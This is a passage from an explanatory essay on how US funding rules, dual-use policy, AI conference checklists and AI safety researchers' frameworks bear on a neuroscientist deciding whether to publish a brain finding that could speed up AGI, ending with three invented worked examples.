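She could ask to hold the recordings back. Applicants have up to 300 words on the form to explain any limits on sharing, and the reasons have to be ethical, legal or technical. NIH's notice does not mention a risk of speeding up AI, so she would have to argue that this risk counts as an ethical reason. To convince NIH staff, she would also have to tell them roughly what she thought the recordings showed.

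Starting in October 2026, a researcher who becomes worried halfway through an NIH-funded project can change her approved data-sharing plan without first getting NIH's permission. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026) tells researchers to report such changes in their regular progress reports instead. They still have to give reasons for limiting what they share.

A theorist who works only with equations and other people's published recordings may have no data to share. On October 5, 2026, NIH also stopped asking recipients of its career development awards for data-sharing plans, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of changes to research rules. The National Science Foundation has its own requirements, and Duke University Libraries' *Changes to Federal Data Management and Sharing Plans* (2026) reports that revised ones took effect in January 2026.

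### Research security

Research security rules are less relevant to dangerous theories than they sound. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must certify to NIH that they run a security program. The program must cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls, which limit sending certain technologies abroad. Since May 2026, senior researchers applying for NIH grants must also certify that they have completed security training within the past 12 months.

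These rules are meant to prevent theft and hidden foreign influence. Good cybersecurity at a university may stop someone from stealing an unpublished theory of the cortex, but security staff won't advise the author on whether to publish it.

### Dual-use research in US policy

In the life sciences, US policy on dual-use research comes closest to a rule about dangerous knowledge. The government issued policies in 2012, 2014 and 2017, then combined their subject matter into a single policy on biological agents and toxins in 2024. A 2025 executive order called for that policy to be replaced. According to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), NIH began that June to end or suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined as work that could make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to transmit.

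On July 20, 2026, the United States Government (2026) replaced the 2024 policy with its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Federal agencies may no longer fund any dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the new definition, research falls into this category if it involves a biological agent, has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful, helping it to spread or resist treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. A biological agent is a toxin, a microbe or other infectious material, or a component of one, that can cause harm.

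A theory of reward learning involves no biological agent, so it falls outside this definition however much it might help someone build AGI. It would have fallen outside the 2024 policy for the same reason.

The policy comes close to the worry about AI in one place, where its definition of serious harm to society includes the effects of an "information hazard". It also requires researchers to consider informational and technological risks when they assess their projects. US officials therefore accept Bostrom's point that knowledge can be harmful in itself, but they apply it only to research that already involves something like a virus or a toxin.

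Neuroscientists still have to deal with the policy, because it uses the term "life sciences" broadly enough to include them. Everyone who applies for federal life sciences money must state in writing whether the project meets the definition. A new federal review body may check up to a quarter of the statements in which applicants answer no, and a researcher who deliberately gives a false answer can lose federal funding for up to five years. Many laboratories use modified viruses to carry genes into mouse neurons, and a researcher completing the statement for such a project has more reason to think about the virus than about any theory she hopes to test with it.

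Another part of the policy bars government funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern", even if the research involves no biological agent. This would rule out a federally funded study of dopamine in mice there. The rule limits where scientists work and who works with them, but not what they may publish.

Agencies must assess research in other countries with inadequate oversight if it "could reasonably pose a threat" to public health, public safety, or economic or national security. This is the only part of the policy that could plausibly cover a theory of learning. An official who believed that a theory of the cortex would bring dangerous AI closer could try to apply it to a laboratory in such a country. That would be a strange use of the rule, since the oversight that agencies have to check concerns the safety and security of biological work. The same theory from a laboratory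 in the United States would face no such assessment.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, such as using software to design a new biological agent, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The White House science office will bring together officials from several agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this as oversight of how scientists use AI in biology, whereas Byrnes worries that AI developers will use a discovery from biology. The policy describes the officials' task broadly enough that they could monitor that too, but nothing in it suggests that they plan to.

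The policy makes only suggestions to journals, and only for papers on research that might be gain-of-function. It suggests that journals consider special review procedures for these papers, and editors may choose to examine them more strictly than usual. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), adds that the government does not intend to impede basic research or its publication.

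Agencies are still working out the details. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) notes that they have 120 days to publish guidance, so the deadline is in mid-November 2026. Until NIH has its own requirements, projects it has flagged as possible gain-of-function research stay on hold, but this does not affect work on theories of learning.

The government could in principle extend this system to brain research, since it has to review the policy at least every four years and take account of new technologies. But the system works best when scientists can foresee the danger. A virologist knows before she starts that her experiment is meant to make a virus spread more easily, so a committee can stop or change it. A neuroscientist usually can't tell in advance whether her recordings will lead to a general learning algorithm. The federal reviewers would also need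 different expertise. The policy lists about a dozen fields for them, including microbiology, cybersecurity and ethics. Neuroscience and AI aren't on the list, though the reviewers may add other areas.

### What neuroscientists mean by dual use

Neuroscientists discuss how people might misuse their work, but they usually focus on dangers other than speeding up AI. *Social impact and governance of AI and neurotechnologies* (Doya, Ema and colleagues, 2022) covers many of these dangers. Its authors include Kenji Doya, a neuroscientist who studies reward learning, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI.

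Military use is among the main concerns of Doya and colleagues. Engineers can adapt self-driving car or medical technology for weapons, so they want even researchers who never work for the military to stay alert to this. They also worry about devices that connect a brain to a computer. These could help people with spinal injuries, but an attacker might hijack one, and healthy people might use them to enhance their abilities, which would make it harder to decide who is responsible for an action.

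Reward learning comes up in a discussion of manipulation. Social media companies use reinforcement learning to choose what people see, with clicks as the reward. A program can earn more clicks by finding out what a person likes, or by gradually changing the person so that their clicks are easier to predict, even if that makes them an extremist.

Doya and colleagues also report other groups' recommendations. The Morningside Group, made up of neuroscientists and AI researchers, chose privacy, identity, agency and equality as its priorities for brain-computer devices. An international summit on neuroethics drew up five questions for neuroscientists, on topics such as how to handle brain tissue and data and whether treatments could reduce a person's autonomy. The last question is where people might use a new finding or technology from neuroscience. This is broad enough to include AI companies,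 but researchers would have to think of them on their own.

Doya and colleagues present speeding up AI as a benefit, not as one of the risks they describe. They argue that studying the brain could still improve AI in at least three areas: using less energy (the brain runs on about 20 watts), learning from less data, and deciding for itself what to do and learn. They expect a better understanding of how the brain learns from so little data to speed up the development of more adaptable AI.

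One of their examples is a theory, which Doya has worked on since the early 2000s, that serotonin, acetylcholine and noradrenaline adjust the settings of the brain's learning, such as the learning rate. In the earlier juice example, a learning rate of 0.1 raised the bell's value from 0.4 to 0.46. A rate of 0.5 would have raised it to 0.7. The higher rate is better if the bell has become a more reliable sign of juice, and worse if that trial was a fluke. A machine that could distinguish these cases and adjust its learning rate accordingly would need less experience. Researchers have already proposed brain-inspired algorithms that adjust such settings according to the machine's uncertainty.

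Later in the same article, Doya and colleagues explain that better AI can lead to worse outcomes for much the same reason as in Byrnes's bank balance example: people rarely manage to describe everything they want, so a more capable machine may do more damage pursuing what they asked for. They compare this to King Midas, who starved after wishing for everything he touched to turn to gold. They also quote a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing expected machines to take control eventually.

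The article therefore contains both ideas behind Byrnes's worry: brain research can make AI more capable, and more capable AI is more dangerous if its goals are wrong. But the solutions in its abstract concern the design and control of AI. The abstract proposes that machines keep learning what people want instead of pursuing a fixed goal, and that society prevent power from becoming too concentrated. It also calls for open discussion that includes the public. This position is reasonable if researchers can solve the problem of goals before lessons from the brain make AI much more capable, but Byrnes doubts that they will.

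Research funders also show interest in using neuroscience to improve AI. The BRAIN Initiative is a large US program that supports brain research, and NeuroAI is research that combines neuroscience with AI. The Transmitter's *Machine learning*, a page of article summaries, describes a workshop where leaders in the field discussed how best to make NeuroAI part of the initiative. The organizers, Grace Hwang and Joe Monaco, seem to have assumed that this was worth doing, since they were asking how to do it.

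Other articles on the same page disagree about how much neuroscience can still offer AI, but the summaries discuss only usefulness, not danger. The *NeuroAI for AI Safety* roadmap is unusual in mentioning the risks.

### AI conferences

Computer scientists have come closer to having a rule. In 2018 Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and his colleagues questioned their field's belief that openness is always good. According to Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Hecht thought researchers should still publish work that might do harm, but should also discuss technologies, laws or other measures that could reduce the harm.

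Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, would have gone further and withheld papers in rare cases. Scharre suggested that one reason to withhold a harmful finding is that it was hard to discover but is easy to reproduce. The cortex's learning rule could fit this description well. Neuroscientists have been looking for it for decades, but if it is simple, an engineer might be able to program it in an afternoon. The circuits behind guilt might be just as hard to work out fully, but much harder to turn into code.

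Axios also reported on compromises between publishing and withholding. Computer security experts who find a serious flaw in a program usually tell its developer first and announce the flaw once there has been time to fix it. AI researchers could similarly hold back a harmful result until they can publish a countermeasure with it. For a theory of the cortex, the countermeasure would be a reliable way to give an AGI safe motives, and nobody knows when that will exist. Researchers could instead publish a result without the code or training data. This would protect a theory of learning much less than it would a large AI system, since engineers can write the code themselves from a good explanation of a learning rule.

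NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, now asks authors to consider the effects of their work. Its code of ethics covers how researchers carry out their work and its broader impact on society, according to the 2026 NeurIPS handbook. Authors also fill in a checklist that includes questions about ethics and social impact, answering "yes", "no" or "n/a". The conference will reject any paper without the checklist before reviewing it, according to a copy of the instructions in *paper information checklist*. In May, NeurIPS (2026) asked for volunteers to review the ethics of submitted papers.

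These rules make authors think about harm, but they are a poor fit for this case. NeurIPS exists to publish better methods for machine learning, so if it treated more capable AI as a harm in itself, it would have to question most of the papers it accepts. For papers built around a practical use, it even tells reviewers that new ideas "that are simple to apply in practice may be especially valuable". Reviewers could therefore praise a simple, general learning rule taken from the brain for being easy to apply, which is also what makes it risky.

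The main conferences on language processing also publish authors' answers to their checklist, which covers a paper's potential impacts. Since 2025, the completed checklist has appeared as an appendix to accepted papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). This helps readers when they can guard against the harm, such as bias in a dataset. But an author who wrote that her learning rule might bring AGI years closer would mainly draw developers' attention to it.

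### Who makes the decision

No US funding rule, dual-use policy or AI conference procedure described here sets out what a neuroscientist should do with a theory that might speed up AI. She can judge for herself whether it is too dangerous to publish, and either withhold it or post it online without asking anyone. Her university must set up a committee for research that could make a virus more dangerous, but not for a theory of the cortex.

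A researcher's coauthors and students are as free as she is to decide whether to publish. They may agree to keep the theory private if she asks, but students need publications, so they have a strong reason to refuse. She also can't expect a reviewer to catch a danger that she has missed. Reviewers for neuroscience journals normally check whether a theory is right and new, and if it is both, they will probably recommend publishing it.

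## How can a researcher decide about one particular finding?

No journal or funder will tell a neuroscientist whether her theory of learning is too dangerous to publish, so she has to judge for herself. A guide written for Convergence Analysis, a research group, builds on Bostrom's definition of an information hazard and suggests asking how large an effect the information could have, and whether other people would still lack it in a few years if she said nothing. Only information that is both powerful and rare needs careful thought. What she had for breakfast doesn't, because it affects almost no one. The fact that nuclear weapons are possible affects everyone, but everyone already knows it, so governments do better to guard uranium than to try to keep that fact secret.

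Most papers on reward in the brain would give AI developers little that is useful or new. AI safety researchers have suggested several ways to think about the few exceptions.

### What the finding leads to

In 2023 Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, compared research to the technology tree in a strategy game, where players must unlock simple technologies before the advanced ones that depend on them. His tree ends in several versions of superintelligent AI, some safe and some disastrous. The hastiest researchers start building a version as soon as anyone unlocks it, so the aim is to unlock a safe one first.

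The other players have different aims: some want to learn as much as they can, some want profits, and some want any version of superintelligence as soon as possible. Steiner therefore judges a technology by whether humanity's chances would improve if it appeared today, given what people already know and are likely to do next. Under this standard, nobody can tell whether a learning rule is good or bad by studying only the rule.

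Byrnes argues that the order of discoveries matters. The cortex's learning rule may lead both to a very capable AI and to one with human motives, but the second also requires an account of social rewards. Publishing the rule now would therefore lead to the capable AI first. If someone had already published the account of social rewards, publishing the rule might do more good than harm.

Steiner suggests starting to fill in the tree by asking who else would want to use a finding, and for what purposes unrelated to safety. He worries more about a finding that would give AI systems an ability they have never had than about one that would make existing products 5 percent better.

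People who disagree about AI will draw different trees. One of Steiner's readers argued that if today's chips couldn't run a dangerous system, even a complete design for one would be harmless until factories made better chips. Another thought today's chips were already good enough and only the algorithm was missing. A neuroscientist who draws a tree can see which disagreements affect her decision, but she still has to judge who is right about them.

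### Safety gained and time lost

The forum post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that research should be judged by how much safer it makes AI relative to how much closer it brings AGI, rather than labeled as either alignment or capabilities, because most alignment techniques do both to some degree. The post gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped a great deal with the kind of alignment that makes a chatbot worth paying for, but much less with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. On this view, the technique deserves criticism because it improved safety too little for how much closer it brought AGI.

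A researcher can turn this into a rough calculation. Let S be the number of percentage points by which publishing a correct finding raises the chance that AGI goes well, ignoring any change in timing. Let T be the number of months by which it brings AGI closer, and v the number of percentage points that each month of preparation is worth. If the finding has a probability p of being correct, the expected gain from publishing is

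p × (S − vT)

This is positive when S/T, the dual-use ratio, is greater than v. For example, suppose publishing would add 0.6 points and remove three months of preparation, so the ratio is 0.2 points per month. If a month of preparation is worth 0.1 points, publishing a correct finding has a net effect of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 points. If a month is worth 0.3 points, the net effect is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 points.

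Some people would even give v a negative value. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, points out that an earlier AGI could be safer if it avoided a computing overhang.

The probability p changes the size of the result but not whether it is positive, so a researcher can't justify publishing a dangerous theory just by saying it is probably wrong. But publishing has other benefits that the formula leaves out, such as helping patients, advancing her students' careers and giving critics a chance to correct her. When p is very small, these can easily outweigh the danger. Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion from the same doubt in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, where he describes refusing to discuss some aspects of AGI because his opinions are "either wrong or infohazards". This is reasonable for opinions in conversation, but less so for a theory that a laboratory spent five years developing and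 that other scientists could test.

All these numbers are guesses, and a researcher who wants to publish has a reason to guess in favor of publishing. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* warns that people who join AI companies to work on alignment tend to settle for projects with a ratio just good enough to sound positive to their acquaintances. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper on how alignment work can do harm, recommends consulting outside experts and having someone try to find flaws in the argument that a project reduces risk.

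### Who explains it, and to whom

Critch argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives it. For example, tools for seeing what happens inside a network can help a safety team detect deception, but they also help engineers understand what they are building and improve it faster.

Interpretability research has accidentally helped make AI more capable at least once. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that introduced a network design able to handle longer texts and stated that it "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research. But they suspect that such accidental help is fairly small, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

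Steiner thinks a researcher shouldn't assume that one paper will make little difference because so many people work on AI. He puts that number at roughly 300,000, compared with about 300 working on alignment. But at one leading machine learning conference in 2022, only about 50 papers concerned robustness, the ability of AI systems to cope with unusual inputs. Most of those papers were about current products, and Steiner guesses that the equivalent of only about ten people were working on the kind of robustness that matters for AGI. Very few people may likewise be working on the brain's learning rule with AGI in mind, so one correct paper could matter a lot.

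Byrnes thinks the speaker matters as well as the audience. He expects people to ignore a stranger who names the right approach to AGI, but they might listen to someone who gives the keynote at a big AI conference, controls research funding or releases code that outperforms everything else available.

A neuroscientist can affect the risk by choosing how to present her theory. A dense paper in a specialist journal will reach few AI developers, while a clear talk with a working demonstration could reach thousands. But safety researchers may also overlook the dense paper. She also can't control how far the theory spreads later, since a famous scientist may read the paper and explain it well.

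### Between publishing and silence

A researcher has more choices than publishing a finding or withholding it. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) observes that researchers already choose which results to promote and to which audiences, and that their usual practice is often not the most open option. A neuroscientist has at least five options short of full publication, each with a weakness.

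A researcher can describe what a brain system computes without explaining how it does so. Byrnes does roughly this when he discusses the cortex. But a good description of the result may be enough for others to work out the method. The Convergence Analysis guide warns of the same risk in releasing any part of a hazardous idea.

A researcher can publish her theory without the code. This slows down people who want to copy a large system, but an engineer can program a simple learning rule from a good explanation. AI agents can now do much of this programming too. Leaving out the code may mostly hinder other neuroscientists who want to check her simulations.

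*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends that researchers share what they learn by default, with an exception for teams that believe they have built a conscious AI. Those teams should share the full technical details only with vetted experts and authorities, because others could copy the system and mistreat it. This approach works better for a system than for a theory, because a team can report how a system behaves without explaining how to build it, but the main result of a theory of learning is the explanation itself.

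A researcher could also share the finding only with people working on safety. Guest and colleagues suggest that decision-makers consider this for findings that would help with both safety and dangerous capabilities. They add that it goes against scientific norms of openness, would probably make the finding harder to check and build on, and will often be inappropriate. They say the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum have expressed some intention to help with such sharing. But leading AI companies founded the forum, so it would be a poor choice for a researcher who wants to keep a theory from AI developers.

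In 2017, Critch described a more gradual version, in which anyone with a possibly dangerous idea first tells three trusted people who reason well about extinction risks, then slowly widens the circle, as software companies test a new feature on a few users first. He thought even a 1 percent chance of causing extinction was reason enough to do this. If 100 people each took an independent 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Thane Ruthenis warned in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* that the people in the circle might still use the idea in their own work.

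She can also delay. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure that combines delay with the options above. Researchers would release material in one of four ways: publicly, publicly with sensitive parts removed, privately to vetted outsiders, or at a later time. Before restricting anything, a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would have to answer five questions:

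1. Who could misuse the material, and how?
2. How likely is this, and how bad would it be?
3. Would removing details or limiting access help?
4. Which kind of release should apply?
5. When, or under what condition, will someone reconsider?

The members would sign a public notice that something had been withheld, and anyone could challenge the decision before a fresh committee. This would make it harder to use danger as an excuse for hiding weak work. But the notice could alert developers, as the American physicists' silence alerted Flerov. Navaie has tested a scoring system for good research practice on eight alignment papers, but this doesn't show whether the committees would decide well what to withhold. A researcher with no committee can still answer the five questions in writing, and answering the last one might keep a short delay from becoming permanent by accident.

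The researcher's remaining option is to change topic. Stephen Casper and Neel Nanda, who both study interpretability, have each said that if research is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. This is good advice for someone choosing a project, but it comes too late for someone who already has the result. Following it also means losing whatever else the research might have found.

A researcher can always share a finding more widely later, but it's almost impossible to restrict it again once it has spread. That is a reason to start with a small circle whenever waiting a few months would do little harm. A few harmless publications are also only weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, because a handful of findings probably have most of the effect on AI progress.

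The three examples below are invented, and so are their numbers. They all assume that a month of preparation is worth 0.1 percentage points.

### A rule for how the cortex assigns credit

The credit assignment problem is how a brain that has made a wrong prediction determines which of its connections to change. Suppose a theorist proposes that each neuron in the cortex receives sensory signals on some branches and other neurons' predictions on different branches, and changes its connections to make the two agree. In her simulations, a small network using this rule learns to recognize handwritten digits from a tenth as many examples as one trained by gradient descent.

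Like most theories of the cortex, this one is probably wrong about the brain, but a developer could still use the rule if it works in a machine. Her simulation is some evidence that it does. For this decision, p should be the chance that the rule still works in larger networks. She can estimate this better by comparing the rule with gradient descent on several small networks of increasing size. If its advantage shrinks as the networks grow, as often happens with promising methods, she has little reason to withhold the finding.

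The rule may also be old, so she should search the machine learning literature as well as her own field's. If it is new and its advantage grows, companies that train large networks could use it within weeks. Safety researchers could use it too, because some suspect that human motives depend on how the brain learns, but most of their current work doesn't need it.

If publishing a rule that works would add 0.5 points through better safety research but bring AGI 12 months closer, S − vT is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7. Even if the rule has only a 5 percent chance of working, the expected loss is 0.035 points, which is a lot if the alternative to AGI going well is human extinction. On these assumptions, she should show the rule to two or three people who know both fields and withhold it if they can't find a fault. She could agree to reconsider if another group publishes something similar. Publishing a partial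 description would be a poor compromise, because announcing that a simple rule learns from a tenth of the examples would encourage others to look for it.

Someone who expects language models to lead to AGI would decide differently, because she would expect the rule to do little to hasten AGI or improve safety. S and T would both be close to zero, so she should publish for the ordinary reasons. Someone who thinks the world is safer if AGI arrives before companies build many more chips would also publish, even if the rule were certain to work.

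### A circuit that makes friendly contact rewarding

Suppose another researcher finds a group of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that become active when a cage-mate touches the mouse, but not when an object does. When she switches them on, dopamine neurons fire, and the mouse keeps returning to the place where she did it. When she switches them off, the mouse loses interest in other mice.

This finding is more likely to be right than the credit assignment rule, because she has tested what the neurons do by controlling them directly. She can be less sure that humans have the same circuit. Other laboratories already study neurons in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant, so someone else may well find her group of neurons within a year or two.

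Safety researchers who want to design better rewards for AI have the most to gain. Byrnes urges them to do this work in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. His companion post, *Reward Function Design*, treats human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions don't produce ruthless, power-seeking agents. The circuit could help explain how at least one of these instincts works.

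If publishing would add 0.3 points and bring AGI one month closer, which subtracts 0.1, the net benefit is 0.2 points. She should publish the paper and the data, and make the work as easy to notice as she can. Byrnes's point about speakers then applies in reverse. A clear summary for alignment researchers or a talk at one of their meetings would increase the benefit, while the circuit does little to help engineers make a machine more intelligent.

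Critch's question about who receives a finding raises a different worry. A company that sells AI companions could copy the reward to make its product seek human company, and the product might learn to keep lonely people talking for hours. That risk would be a reason to discuss the misuse in the paper, but it has little to do with how soon AGI arrives.

Marblestone, who thinks AI mainly lacks the brain's reward functions, discussed this again in December 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. People who agree with him would be more cautious about this circuit. A mouse has to learn who its cage-mates are, so if the paper explains how this knowledge reaches an inborn circuit, it might reveal a general method for connecting rewards to learned ideas. If that brought AGI six months closer, the result would be 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.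 The researcher could then publish what the circuit does and hold back her explanation of how it recognizes a friend. That would be a sensible compromise, but other laboratories would immediately start looking for the missing part.

### A new reading of old dopamine data

Suppose a third researcher reanalyzes public recordings of dopamine neurons. She concludes that a burst of activity represents the prediction error multiplied by a learning rate, which changes with how predictable the animal's surroundings are.

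The researcher found the pattern after looking at the data, so it could easily be a coincidence. She can check by predicting what another laboratory's recordings will show before she opens them. Neuroscientists have long proposed part of the idea, that chemicals in the brain adjust its learning rate, and engineers already use methods that adjust a network's learning rate during training. Since anyone can download the recordings, another person or an AI system could notice the same pattern at any time.

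Safety researchers would need to know about this finding if they planned to work out an animal's rewards from its dopamine signals. In the earlier juice example, the bell had a value of 0.4 and the error was 0.6, so the reward was 1. If the animal's learning rate had halved since the researchers calibrated their measurements, the burst would be half as large. Someone who assumed the burst reflected only the error would read the error as 0.3 and calculate a reward of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and an AI system built with these figures would value the wrong things.

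The researcher should publish everything, including her analysis code, so that other scientists can find mistakes in it. If publishing adds 0.05 points but loses 0.01 by bringing AGI about three days (0.1 months) closer, the net gain is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 points. This is small, but it adds to the ordinary benefits to neuroscience and medicine.

A researcher who shares Byrnes's expectation that AGI will keep learning from experience might hesitate to publish, because the data might show that the brain adjusts its learning rate better than existing methods do. She could publish the pattern without the equation for how the brain sets the rate, but this would probably delay developers by only a few weeks, because readers could fit an equation to the same recordings. If she thought the equation was dangerous, she would have to withhold the pattern too, and hope that nobody else looked at the data.
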